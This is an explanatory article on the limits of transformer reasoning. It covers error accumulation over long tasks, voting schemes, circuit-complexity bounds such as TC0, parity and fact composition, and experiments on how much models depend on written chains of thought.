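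The exception was ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. Without using the word "addition", they then told it to split the numbers into digits, reverse them, add them in pairs and carry. With this one method, Pro's results followed the curve. This supports their explanation, and it means that the earlier errors came from switching between methods as well as from noise.

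The formula also explains why a gradual decline can look like a collapse. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tower of Hanoi, the fitted values are $r = 0.000075$ and $q = 3$, which give an accuracy of 98% for six disks, 52% for seven and 11% for eight. Accuracy changes smoothly with the number of moves, but each extra disk doubles that number, so accuracy plotted against the number of disks drops suddenly. The drop is close to where Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw the same model fail, although they used different prompts.

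In this account, the error is already in the vector before the software samples a token. That fits the finding that DeepSeek-R1 did no better without random sampling.

A good fit doesn't prove that attention noise is the cause, though. Many processes produce a curve that stays flat and then drops, and having two adjustable numbers per task and model makes a good fit easier to get. The fit is also about equally good if the variance grows in proportion to length rather than to its square. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the square because it gives values of $q$ that are easier to interpret.

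They did test one practical prediction, that labelling each digit with its place should help if irrelevant tokens distract the model. They had Flash multiply numbers by treating them as polynomials, so that the hundreds digit, for example, became the coefficient of $x^2$. The length at which accuracy drops rose from about 7 digits to 16, above Pro's 11 with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also told the model to check its conversions carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

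### Longer tasks, smaller steps and voting

A small reduction in the error rate can have a large effect on long tasks. With independent errors and an accuracy of $p$ per step, a model has an even chance of completing $n$ steps when:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy the number rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,900. Both improvements would look negligible on a test of single steps, but each makes the manageable task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) is named for this effect and directly measures how well standard and reasoning models carry out many steps of an artificial task.

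Developers can also reduce errors by adding software around the model, without changing the transformer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle requiring more than a million steps without a mistake. The system divides the task into the smallest possible subtasks, has the model answer each one several times, and takes a vote among the answers.

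Splitting a task into small subtasks helps if errors grow with the length of the text. In the earlier example, accuracy is 98% at length 50 but 22% at length 200. Four separate blocks of 50 steps, each starting afresh from the correct position, would all succeed $0.98^4 \approx 92\%$ of the time.

Voting reduces the remaining errors. Suppose that three independent answers each have a 1% chance of being wrong. Even if wrong answers always agree with one another, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are:

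$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

This is still far too high for a million steps. The table extends the calculation to larger votes.

| Answers per step | Chance of a wrong majority | Expected errors in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 298 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

With nine answers per step, the system would finish the whole task without an error about 99% of the time. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of answers, while each additional pair of answers reduces the error rate by a factor of about 30.

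Voting depends on the answers failing independently. If all copies of a model make the same mistake on 0.1% of the steps, a million-step task will contain about 1,000 errors no matter how many votes are taken. Shared errors are common in other tasks. In the car-wash test, 33 of the 53 models chose "walk" in all ten runs, so a vote among each of those models' runs would have returned the wrong answer. The million-step system flags suspicious answers to reduce shared errors. Tower of Hanoi also suits this approach unusually well because it divides naturally into tiny steps that each have a definite right answer.

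### Missing reasoning or noisy execution?

Long logical proofs are another useful test because they require both a sound method and accurate execution. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) gave eight reasoning models sets of rules and facts in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A typical rule might be that X may sign for Y if Y trusts X and X is an adult. To prove that Ann may sign for Ben, a model has to show that Ben trusts Ann and that Ann is an adult, each of which may depend on further rules.

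The researchers kept the logic simple by having only one rule lead to each conclusion, so a model never had to choose between routes or backtrack. They varied the depth (the number of rules in the longest chain) from 0 to 22. Because most rules had several conditions, the deepest problems ran to about 62,000 tokens. Half the statements were provable, so guessing would score 50%.

Most models were close to that level beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, still scored 67% at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog program solves the largest problems in half a second. The models were limited to 64,000 or 82,000 output tokens, and the two Qwen3.5 models often reached the limit, so a higher limit might raise some of the scores.

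As the problems grew, the models increasingly answered "unprovable". Al-Negheimish and colleagues interpret this as giving up, but accumulated lookup errors would have the same effect. A proof needs every fact, so overlooking one makes a provable statement seem unprovable. In summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning on such failures, the first steps are correct, but a later step treats a given fact as missing.

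Some correct answers also lacked a sound basis. At the greatest depth, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 statements unprovable but identified the missing fact for only 34 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in about 11% of 91 cases. These counts rely largely on GPT-5.5's reading of the explanations, a tenth of which the researchers checked by hand.

A further experiment separated the length of the text from the depth of the proof. When the statement was one of the listed facts, four open-weight models averaged 99.1% accuracy with the usual short texts and 85.5% with texts of about 2,600 tokens. At that longer length, accuracy fell further as proofs deepened, to 68.3% at depth 10. The first drop is what one would expect if irrelevant tokens interfere with attention, and the second shows that each additional step adds to the risk of error.

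So the collapse comes from both noisy execution and the lack of a method, in proportions that depend on the task. Noisy execution is the better explanation where the method is known and repetitive. Supplying the method made no difference in the Apple experiments, but it should have helped if the models had simply lacked one. In most of Raju and Netrapalli's experiments, accuracy followed a smooth curve.

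Gaps in strategy, as well as noise, seem to cause these errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not get well past eight disks in Hanoi even when asked for only a few moves at a time. It should have if the growing text were the only problem. When two copies worked together, they made legal moves without a plan. The same model's trouble with tightly constrained river crossings and its inconsistent addition also suggest gaps in strategy.

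Neither cause sets a fixed limit on what transformers can do. On Tower of Hanoi, the fitted noise level $r$ was about twelve times as high for DeepSeek-R1 as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both are transformers, and a different prompt cut Flash's noise in multiplication to about a sixth of its original level. LeCun's argument is more persuasive as a claim about reliability. Any error rate above zero will spoil a long enough task unless something catches the errors, and models catch their own errors less often as the task gets harder.

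## What a transformer cannot compute without writing out steps

Noise and gaps in strategy can cause errors in a long calculation even when a suitable method exists. Some researchers go further and argue that, for certain problems, no setting of the weights could produce the right answer in a single forward pass. Their argument comes from circuit complexity, a branch of computer science that measures how many steps of a calculation must happen one after another, even if a machine can do many steps at once.

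### Circuits, depth and TC0

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

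Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by a family of circuits built from threshold gates, with the same depth for every input length $n$ and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1. For example, a majority vote is a threshold gate with $k$ set just above half the number of inputs. NC1 allows only gates with two inputs, but lets the depth grow in proportion to $\log n$, so doubling the input length adds a fixed number of levels.

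Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer's forward pass fits inside TC0. They assumed that the number of layers is fixed and that every number inside the model has a precision proportional to $\log n$ bits. That is about enough to record a position in the text, since 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 positions. The proof replaces each part of the model with a circuit:

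- Most operations, such as comparing one query with one key, involve only a few numbers and therefore $c\log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$. A circuit can look up the result in a table with one row per possible input. The table has $2^{c\log_2 n} = n^c$ rows, which is a fixed power of $n$, and the circuit needs a depth of only 3.
- Attention also has to add up $n$ numbers, one for each position. Threshold circuits can do this at some fixed depth, $s$.
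- A model with $L$ layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth $3 + (9 + 2s)L$.

The length $n$ does not appear in the last expression, so the depth stays the same however long the input gets. Merrill and Sabharwal connect this fixed depth with the transformer's main practical advantage, its ability to process all positions at once, which makes training fast. They suspect that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

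The bound applies to one forward pass, not to a model that writes out its steps.

### Where logical problems fall

Several well-known classes contain TC0:

$$\mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{NL} \subseteq \mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{NP}$$

P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the input length. NP contains those whose solutions it can check that quickly, and NL contains those it can solve with very little memory if it may guess. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that nobody has even proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0.

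A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be converted into it by simple means. If TC0 is smaller than the class, a complete problem lies outside TC0, and no transformer can solve it in one pass for inputs of every length. The table applies this to some common logical tasks.

| Task | Example | Difficulty | Outside TC0 if |
|---|---|---|---|
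| Evaluating a formula with known truth values | "(A or B) and not C", where A, B and C are all true | NC1-complete | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Chaining rules with one condition | If A then B; if B then C | NL-complete | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Chaining rules with several conditions | If A and B then C | P-complete | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether an argument with "and", "or" and "not" is valid | A or B; not A; so B | coNP-complete | TC0 ≠ NP |
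| Deciding validity when "all" and "some" can also describe relations | Everyone trusts someone; so someone is trusted | Undecidable | Always |

The class coNP is defined like NP, except that short proofs exist for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. For example, a short counterexample can show that an argument is invalid. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, it is also smaller than all the larger classes, so this one belief supports every conditional entry in the table.

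The difficulties in the last two rows apply to all computers, not just transformers. No known method can quickly decide every argument in the fourth row. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can decide every case in the fifth.

The table also can't explain most logical errors on short questions. Syllogisms, for example, have a limited number of forms, so a small circuit could store whether each one is valid. When a model rejects a valid syllogism because its conclusion is unbelievable, the error therefore doesn't come from too little depth.

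### Following a series of swaps

The reason for the suspected gap between TC0 and NC1 is easier to see in a problem that involves following changes in order. Suppose that five boxes hold the balls A, B, C, D and E, and that someone swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 5:

$$ABCDE \to BACDE \to BCADE \to BCEDA$$

Ball A ends up in box 5. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, the result is $CAEDB$, with ball A in box 2. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to determine where the balls end up.

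A machine can still do some of the work in parallel. The first two swaps together move the contents of box 1 to box 3, box 2 to box 1, and box 3 to box 2. That combined move doesn't depend on which ball is where, so the machine can combine the first swap with the second at the same time as the third with the fourth, the fifth with the sixth, and so on. Eight swaps become four moves, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. For 1,000 swaps, it takes ten rounds.

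The number of rounds grows with $\log n$, which NC1 allows and TC0 does not. With five or more balls, this problem is NC1-complete, so a constant-depth solution would make the two classes equal. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) collects older theorems which imply that the problem is in TC0 with four or fewer balls. Merrill and colleagues show that the five-ball problem can be encoded in more familiar tasks, including tracking variables in a Python program and following a chess game in which each move lists only the starting and ending squares.

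### Why a limit for all lengths allows success at one length

The TC0 bound doesn't rule out a stored table of answers for inputs of a fixed length, but such a table soon becomes impractically large as the length grows. Five boxes allow ten different swaps, so a table covering every sequence of 20 swaps would need $10^{20}$ rows.

Combining swaps in pairs is much cheaper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a slightly idealized transformer can handle a sequence of length $n$ with

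$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5$$

layers, where $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up. The result covers any task that a reader could do from left to right while remembering one of a fixed number of states, such as the 120 possible arrangements of five balls. Doubling the length costs four more layers. The paper gives a maximum length of 107 for a model with 32 layers and 440,000 for one with 80. Those figures leave out the rounding, and with it, the formula guarantees 64 and about 262,000, which are still long sequences.

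The same paper gives a similar formula for the number of layers needed to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, which is the one-condition chaining problem in the table. The construction uses $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers for $n$ points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. It also uses $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 points. With 80 layers, the formula allows 2.1 billion points, but the practical obstacle is the blank tokens, which would number about $10^{28}$.

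Small transformers can learn to follow rearrangements in this way. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models from scratch on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five items. The models had to give the running result at every position in a single forward pass. The researchers recorded how far into a sequence the best model of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. According to a line fitted to the results, a six-layer model could follow about 23 rearrangements and a 24-layer model about 310. Extra width helped much less, as doubling it in six-layer models added only about seven rearrangements.

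Large pretrained models often fail at tasks well within these limits. Altabaa and colleagues tested five models with reasoning turned off, and all five failed to compute majority votes over long inputs, though a single threshold gate can do this.

### Long addition is within the bound

Confusion about these limits has led to claims that are too strong. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, states that transformers with a constant number of layers "cannot, for instance, compute multi-digit addition". It describes a carry as a message that has to travel through the digits one place at a time.

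A circuit doesn't have to add one place at a time, as a person does on paper. In $2997 + 1005$, the ones add up to 12, which produces a carry. The tens and the hundreds each add up to 9, so they pass on any carry that reaches them. The thousands therefore receive a carry, and the answer is 4002. In general, a place receives a carry exactly when some place to its right has digits adding up to 10 or more and every place in between adds up to 9. A circuit can test all these combinations at once, at a depth that doesn't grow with the number of digits. AND, OR and NOT gates are enough for this, so the circuit doesn't need threshold gates.

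Attention suits this method too. At each place, it can find the nearest place to the right whose digits don't add up to 9. If those digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and otherwise there isn't.

Multiplication is harder because the usual method adds up many shifted copies of one number, but it is also in TC0. Merrill and colleagues cite proofs that threshold circuits of fixed depth can add or multiply $n$ numbers with $n$ bits each.

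TC0 is only an upper bound on what a transformer can compute, so a transformer may not be able to solve every problem in the class, and even when it can, training may not find the weights. But addition is in TC0, so the bound can't explain the mistakes in long addition that Raju and Netrapalli recorded, which may come from noise or inconsistent methods.

### Parity is possible but fragile

Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. It is the same problem as working out whether nested "not"s cancel out, or whether a light is on after many flips of the switch. The order of the flips doesn't matter, which makes parity easier than tracking swaps.

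A threshold circuit can solve it at depth 2. Let $T_k$ be 1 if the string has at least $k$ ones, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$T_1 - T_2 + T_3 - T_4 + \dots$$

is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1011, which has three ones, the sum is $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$. The first level of the circuit computes all the $T_k$, and a single gate at the second level combines them.

Transformers have trouble with parity because the answer depends on every bit. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, first considered "hard" attention, where each head takes information from only one position. Hahn proved that fixing a small share of the bits can draw all the attention to them, so that the output depends on only a few of the remaining bits, however many there are. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the right answer but not the model's, so no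 transformer with hard attention can compute parity for long strings.

Real models use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. Hahn proved that, with soft attention, changing one input symbol moves the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the input length. If a head averages 1,000 bits equally, flipping one changes the average by 0.001. The model therefore gives almost the same probabilities to a string and to its neighbour with the opposite parity, so it might assign "odd" a probability of 50.1% for one and 49.9% for the other. Choosing the more probable answer would still be correct in both cases, so the proof limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy.

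The proof also leaves out layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used it to build by hand a transformer that recognizes parity with perfect accuracy and nearly full confidence. Layer normalization can multiply a difference of 0.001 between two vectors by 1,000, which makes the difference easy to detect but also enlarges the effect of any small error in the weights.

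Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this fragility is unavoidable. They used a quantity called average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$:

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ flipped})\,\}$$

For strings of about 100 bits, the average sensitivity of parity is about 100. For a majority vote it is only about 8, because flipping one bit changes the result only when the vote is close. For a function that returns the first bit, it is 1.

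Suppose a model computes such a function perfectly, answering $+1$ or $-1$, and someone then changes all its weights by a tiny random amount. Hahn and Rofin proved that for long enough strings, the average squared change in its answers is at least about $as_n(f)/n$. For parity, this lower bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of a model that always answers 0. For a majority vote, the bound approaches zero as $n$ grows. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very narrow region, which training can easily miss because it adjusts the weights in small steps.

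Their experiments fit this account. They trained small transformers to answer in a single pass on strings of 4 to 30 bits. In the models that learned parity, small random changes to the weights did steadily more damage as the strings got longer. For majority vote, the damage was far smaller and hardly rose with length. This difference also matches the results of Altabaa and colleagues, whose small transformers learned majority but not parity.

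The theorem does not fully explain those results. It applies only as strings become very long, whereas Altabaa and colleagues' models failed on eight bits. Some of Hahn and Rofin's models learned parity on longer strings than that, so details of the training must also matter. The theorem also covers transformers that read in both directions, not the left-to-right kind that most chatbots use, and it describes how the loss varies with a model's weights, not how training changes those weights. Writing out the running parity removes the difficulty, because each step then depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next bit of the string.

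### Composing two functions

Some questions require a model to look up one fact and use the result to look up another. A prompt might list people's mothers ("John's mother is Helen") and professions ("Helen is a doctor"), then ask for the profession of John's mother. Mathematicians call this function composition. If $g$ gives a person's mother and $f$ gives a person's profession, the answer is $f(g(\text{John}))$.

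*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably when the lists are long. The paper imagines three people: Faye, who has the list of professions, Grace, who has the list of mothers, and Xavier, who has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier, but not to each other.

Grace only has to send "Helen". Faye doesn't know that Helen is the person who matters, so she has to describe her whole list. If the list has $n$ entries, each with $n$ possible values, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and it takes $n\log_2 n$ bits to tell them all apart. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message, so Xavier will get some questions wrong.

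One attention layer works under the same restriction. At John's position, each head computes a weighted average over the prompt. The list of professions contributes a weighted sum, which consists of $d$ numbers, and one more number for the total weight. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, this comes to $H(d+1)p$ bits, so the layer must make mistakes if

$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$$

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is $32 \times 129 \times 16 = 66{,}048$ bits, so the layer must fail on some questions once the lists have more than about 5,300 entries. The paper also gives a minimum error rate for random lists, which works out at about 17% for 10,000 entries.

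This argument fails for a transformer with two layers, because the first layer can copy "Helen" to John's position and the second can use "Helen" to find "doctor". Modern language models have dozens of layers, so the proof doesn't explain why they fail to combine two facts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only one layer, though they suspect that deeper models have the same weakness.

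*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach to any fixed number of layers by treating each layer as one round of messages. For every number of layers, there is a longer chain of functions that a model cannot compose in one pass unless its vectors are wide enough for the size of the functions. Unlike the TC0 results, this proof doesn't depend on an unproved belief about complexity classes. But as Peng told Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, "If your model gets larger, you can solve much harder problems", although the difficulty returns if the problems grow too.

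The limit is also much higher than one fact per layer. Yuan and colleagues write that a model with $M$ layers can pass information along only $M$ positions, whatever its width. But attention can connect two distant positions in a single layer, and different positions can combine facts at the same time, as in the example of the swaps. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculated that with sufficiently wide vectors, $L$ layers can follow a chain of between

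$$2^{L-1} - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

steps, depending on the order in which the prompt lists the facts. For ten layers, that is between 511 and 9,841 steps. They also trained a transformer with three layers that reached the predicted maximum.

### How many facts models combine in practice

Language models combine far fewer facts than this when they have to answer immediately. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning off. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names and mixed in with 16 similar chains of facts, all three models combined up to three facts with at least 94% accuracy. With six facts, Kimi was 29% accurate and the other two did no better than chance.

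When the models had to recall the facts from memory, accuracy was only 37% to 64% for two facts and at most 12% for four or more, even though the models knew every fact separately. A lack of layers can't explain the failures with two facts, because the same models could combine three facts given in the prompt.

The form of the question also made a large difference. Given an artificial network of linked points, the models named a neighbour of the starting point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, showed the same pattern, so size alone did not solve the problem.

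A model that correctly combines familiar facts may have seen the combined answer during training. To rule this out, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This shows that a model can join facts it has never seen together in a forward pass, though not reliably.

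Newer models do better with real facts, though not in every case. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. The newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

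Part of the problem with memory may be where a model stores its facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies of models' internal workings, which found that a model often retrieves the intermediate answer but its higher layers then fail to use it. For example, if the layers that retrieve Helen's profession come before the one that identifies Helen, the model can't look up her profession in the same pass. This is less of a problem for a fact in the prompt, because any later layer can look for it there.

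Ordinary training seems to teach this skill slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of various designs on up to a trillion tokens and asked them for a person's year of birth. Every model scored at least 99.1% when one fact was enough, but most did little better than guessing when they had to go through another person to find the year. Only transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

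The training objective may be part of the cause. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on an artificial text and tested them on questions whose intermediate answer had not appeared in any two-fact training question. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. They then designed three modified transformers that explicitly pass on the intermediate answer. Two of these answered nearly all the questions when training rewarded only the final answer. When one of these designs had to predict every token, as ordinary language models do, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

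## What written reasoning adds, and whether training finds it

A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes out its steps runs those layers again for every token. Proofs show that this lifts the TC0 limit in principle, but the evidence is more mixed on whether training produces a model that makes good use of the extra steps.

### How a written step adds depth

Parity, which is hard for a transformer to learn in one pass, becomes a series of easy steps in writing. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th bit and $p_i$ is the parity of the first $i$ bits, then

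$$p_0 = 0, \qquad p_i = (p_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 2$$

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. For the string 1011, a model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that the number of ones is odd.

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. A vector at layer 5 can use vectors from layer 4 at earlier positions, but never a result from layer 30. Writing a token turns a result from the top layer into an input to the bottom one. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens, the longest series of dependent operations can grow from $L$ layers to about $L(T+1)$. For a 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens, that is about 32,000 layers.

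Written reasoning helps only if its tokens contain intermediate results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, cite a 2022 experiment in which a model did no better when it wrote only a row of dots before its answer than when it answered directly.

### What a given number of steps can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write. They compared it with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. If a transformer may write $t(n)$ tokens for an input of length $n$, the problems it can solve, $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$, satisfy

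$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The transformer can solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, but it can't solve problems for which the machine needs more than about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of tape. The table shows what this means for different numbers of steps.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
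|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Little more than in a single pass |
| Proportional to $n$ | Any task that a reader could do from left to right with a fixed number of states, such as parity or tracking five balls |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Also whether a path connects two points in a network |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof of the first inclusion uses one written token per machine step. For parity, attention finds the next bit of the string, the last written token gives the parity so far, and the layer's small network combines them. To simulate a full Turing machine, the model must also keep track of the tape. Each token records only what changed at that step, and the model recovers a cell's content by finding the latest token that records a write to it.

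This construction needs an idealized transformer. Attention must divide its weight equally among the best-matching positions, a position must not attend to itself, and layer normalization must take a slightly more general form than usual. Numerical precision must also grow with the logarithm of the total length. The upper bound holds with or without the special attention and normalization.

The last row of the table includes chaining rules with several conditions, which no single pass can do at every length if TC0 is smaller than P. It doesn't include deciding whether an argument with "and", "or" and "not" is valid, unless P equals NP. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes known results, including that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps. Even then, they can't solve problems that no machine can decide.

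Li and colleagues proved a similar theorem, that a transformer can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens, one for the output of each gate. To evaluate "(A or B) and not C" when all three are true, it writes 1 for "A or B", 0 for "not C" and 0 for the whole formula. Each position's vector contains the type of the next gate and the location of its inputs. The model's numbers need only a fixed precision, but because these vectors store the circuit, the theorem allows a different model for every input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one model for all lengths.

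The circuit approach also explains why a few steps add little. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible chains. A shallow circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from the ones before. With $\log_2 n$ such tokens there are only $n$ chains to check, so a shallow circuit can still solve the problem.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch to follow rearrangements of five items. Models trained with written steps learned the task well, while those trained without them mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one item out of five. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so to test whether this explained the improvement, the researchers trained a third group to predict the running results without ever receiving them as input. These models did not learn the task well either, which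 suggests that the benefit comes mainly from feeding the results back in.

### What the theorems leave out

Real models have a maximum context length, so none of them can simulate every Turing machine. Some of the models in the Tower of Hanoi experiments had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which allows even a quadratic number of steps, $n^2$, only for inputs of up to about 250 tokens.

Computation also limits written reasoning. Every new token attends to all earlier ones, so the total work for $n$ input tokens and $t$ generated tokens grows roughly with $(n+t)^2$. If $t = n^2$, doubling the input multiplies the work by about 16, whereas an ordinary program can search a network for a path in time proportional to the network's size. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer "likely intractable in practice".

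The constructions also assume that every step is right. In a running parity, a single wrong token makes all the later ones wrong, unless the model happens to make a second mistake. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, separate this cost from the benefit of working in steps. Their example is $7 \times 26$:

$$7 \times 2 = 14, \qquad 10 \times 14 = 140, \qquad 7 \times 6 = 42, \qquad 140 + 42 = 182$$

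A model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can answer this new question, because each step is familiar. But if it writes $7 \times 2 = 15$, it then has to calculate $10 \times 15$, and doing that correctly doesn't fix the earlier error.

They prove that the resulting error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially. A simple version of the idea assumes that each step adds an error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $\lambda$. After $K$ steps, the total is:

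$$E_K = \varepsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{K-1})$$

After ten steps, this is about $2\varepsilon$ if $\lambda = 0.5$, $10\varepsilon$ if $\lambda = 1$, and $1{,}023\varepsilon$ if $\lambda = 2$. So whether a long chain helps depends on the task as well as on the model's accuracy at each step.

These theorems concern what a transformer can express, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their constructions do not show that it can learn to use intermediate steps effectively.

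### Erasing the chain

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trained model can still do without its chain of thought. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach. A model whose chain is replaced with filler has only a fixed number of passes left, so its accuracy on long inputs can't exceed that ceiling, however it was trained.

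The main test was to follow a series of rearrangements of five items, where each rearrangement was made up of an even number of swaps. There are 60 possible results, so guessing is right about 1.7% of the time. For long inputs, that is also the ceiling on accuracy, assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

Small four-layer transformers that learned to write out a chain of running results reached 100.0% accuracy at every length up to 128. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer still depended on the chain. At length 32, they scored between 70.9% and 80.4% with it and between 1.4% and 1.9% without it.

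Among models that had learned to answer without a chain of thought, those with four layers could follow about 30 rearrangements and those with eight could follow about 110. The limit therefore matters only when the input is too long for the model's depth.

The theory doesn't account for every failure in these experiments. Models trained to write only every second, or every $k$-th, running result stayed at chance. Yet a four-layer model can follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so it should be able to combine two of them between tokens. Training probably did not find the solution.

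The same caution applies to larger models. The researchers described the task in words as a series of rotations of an object and gave it to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler or no chain, no model scored above 3.0%. But the models did equally badly without a chain on two related tasks that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly, so the ceiling can't explain those failures. It also can't explain the failures at four rotations, which are well within what a few layers can compute.

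On mathematics tests, replacing the chain of thought with filler reduced accuracy by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. All four models tested, Qwen3-32B and three distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost between 0.52 and 0.60 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B lost 0.69 on the 2025 test and 0.82 on the 2024 test. Nobody knows the best score a transformer could get on these tests in one pass, so the losses show only what these particular models can't do without written reasoning.

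### Why dependence is not faithfulness

He and colleagues also kept only part of the chain or changed its order. Given the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B answered 33.3% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38.3% of the problems. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60.0% and 68.3%. Shuffling whole sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, but scrambling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain.

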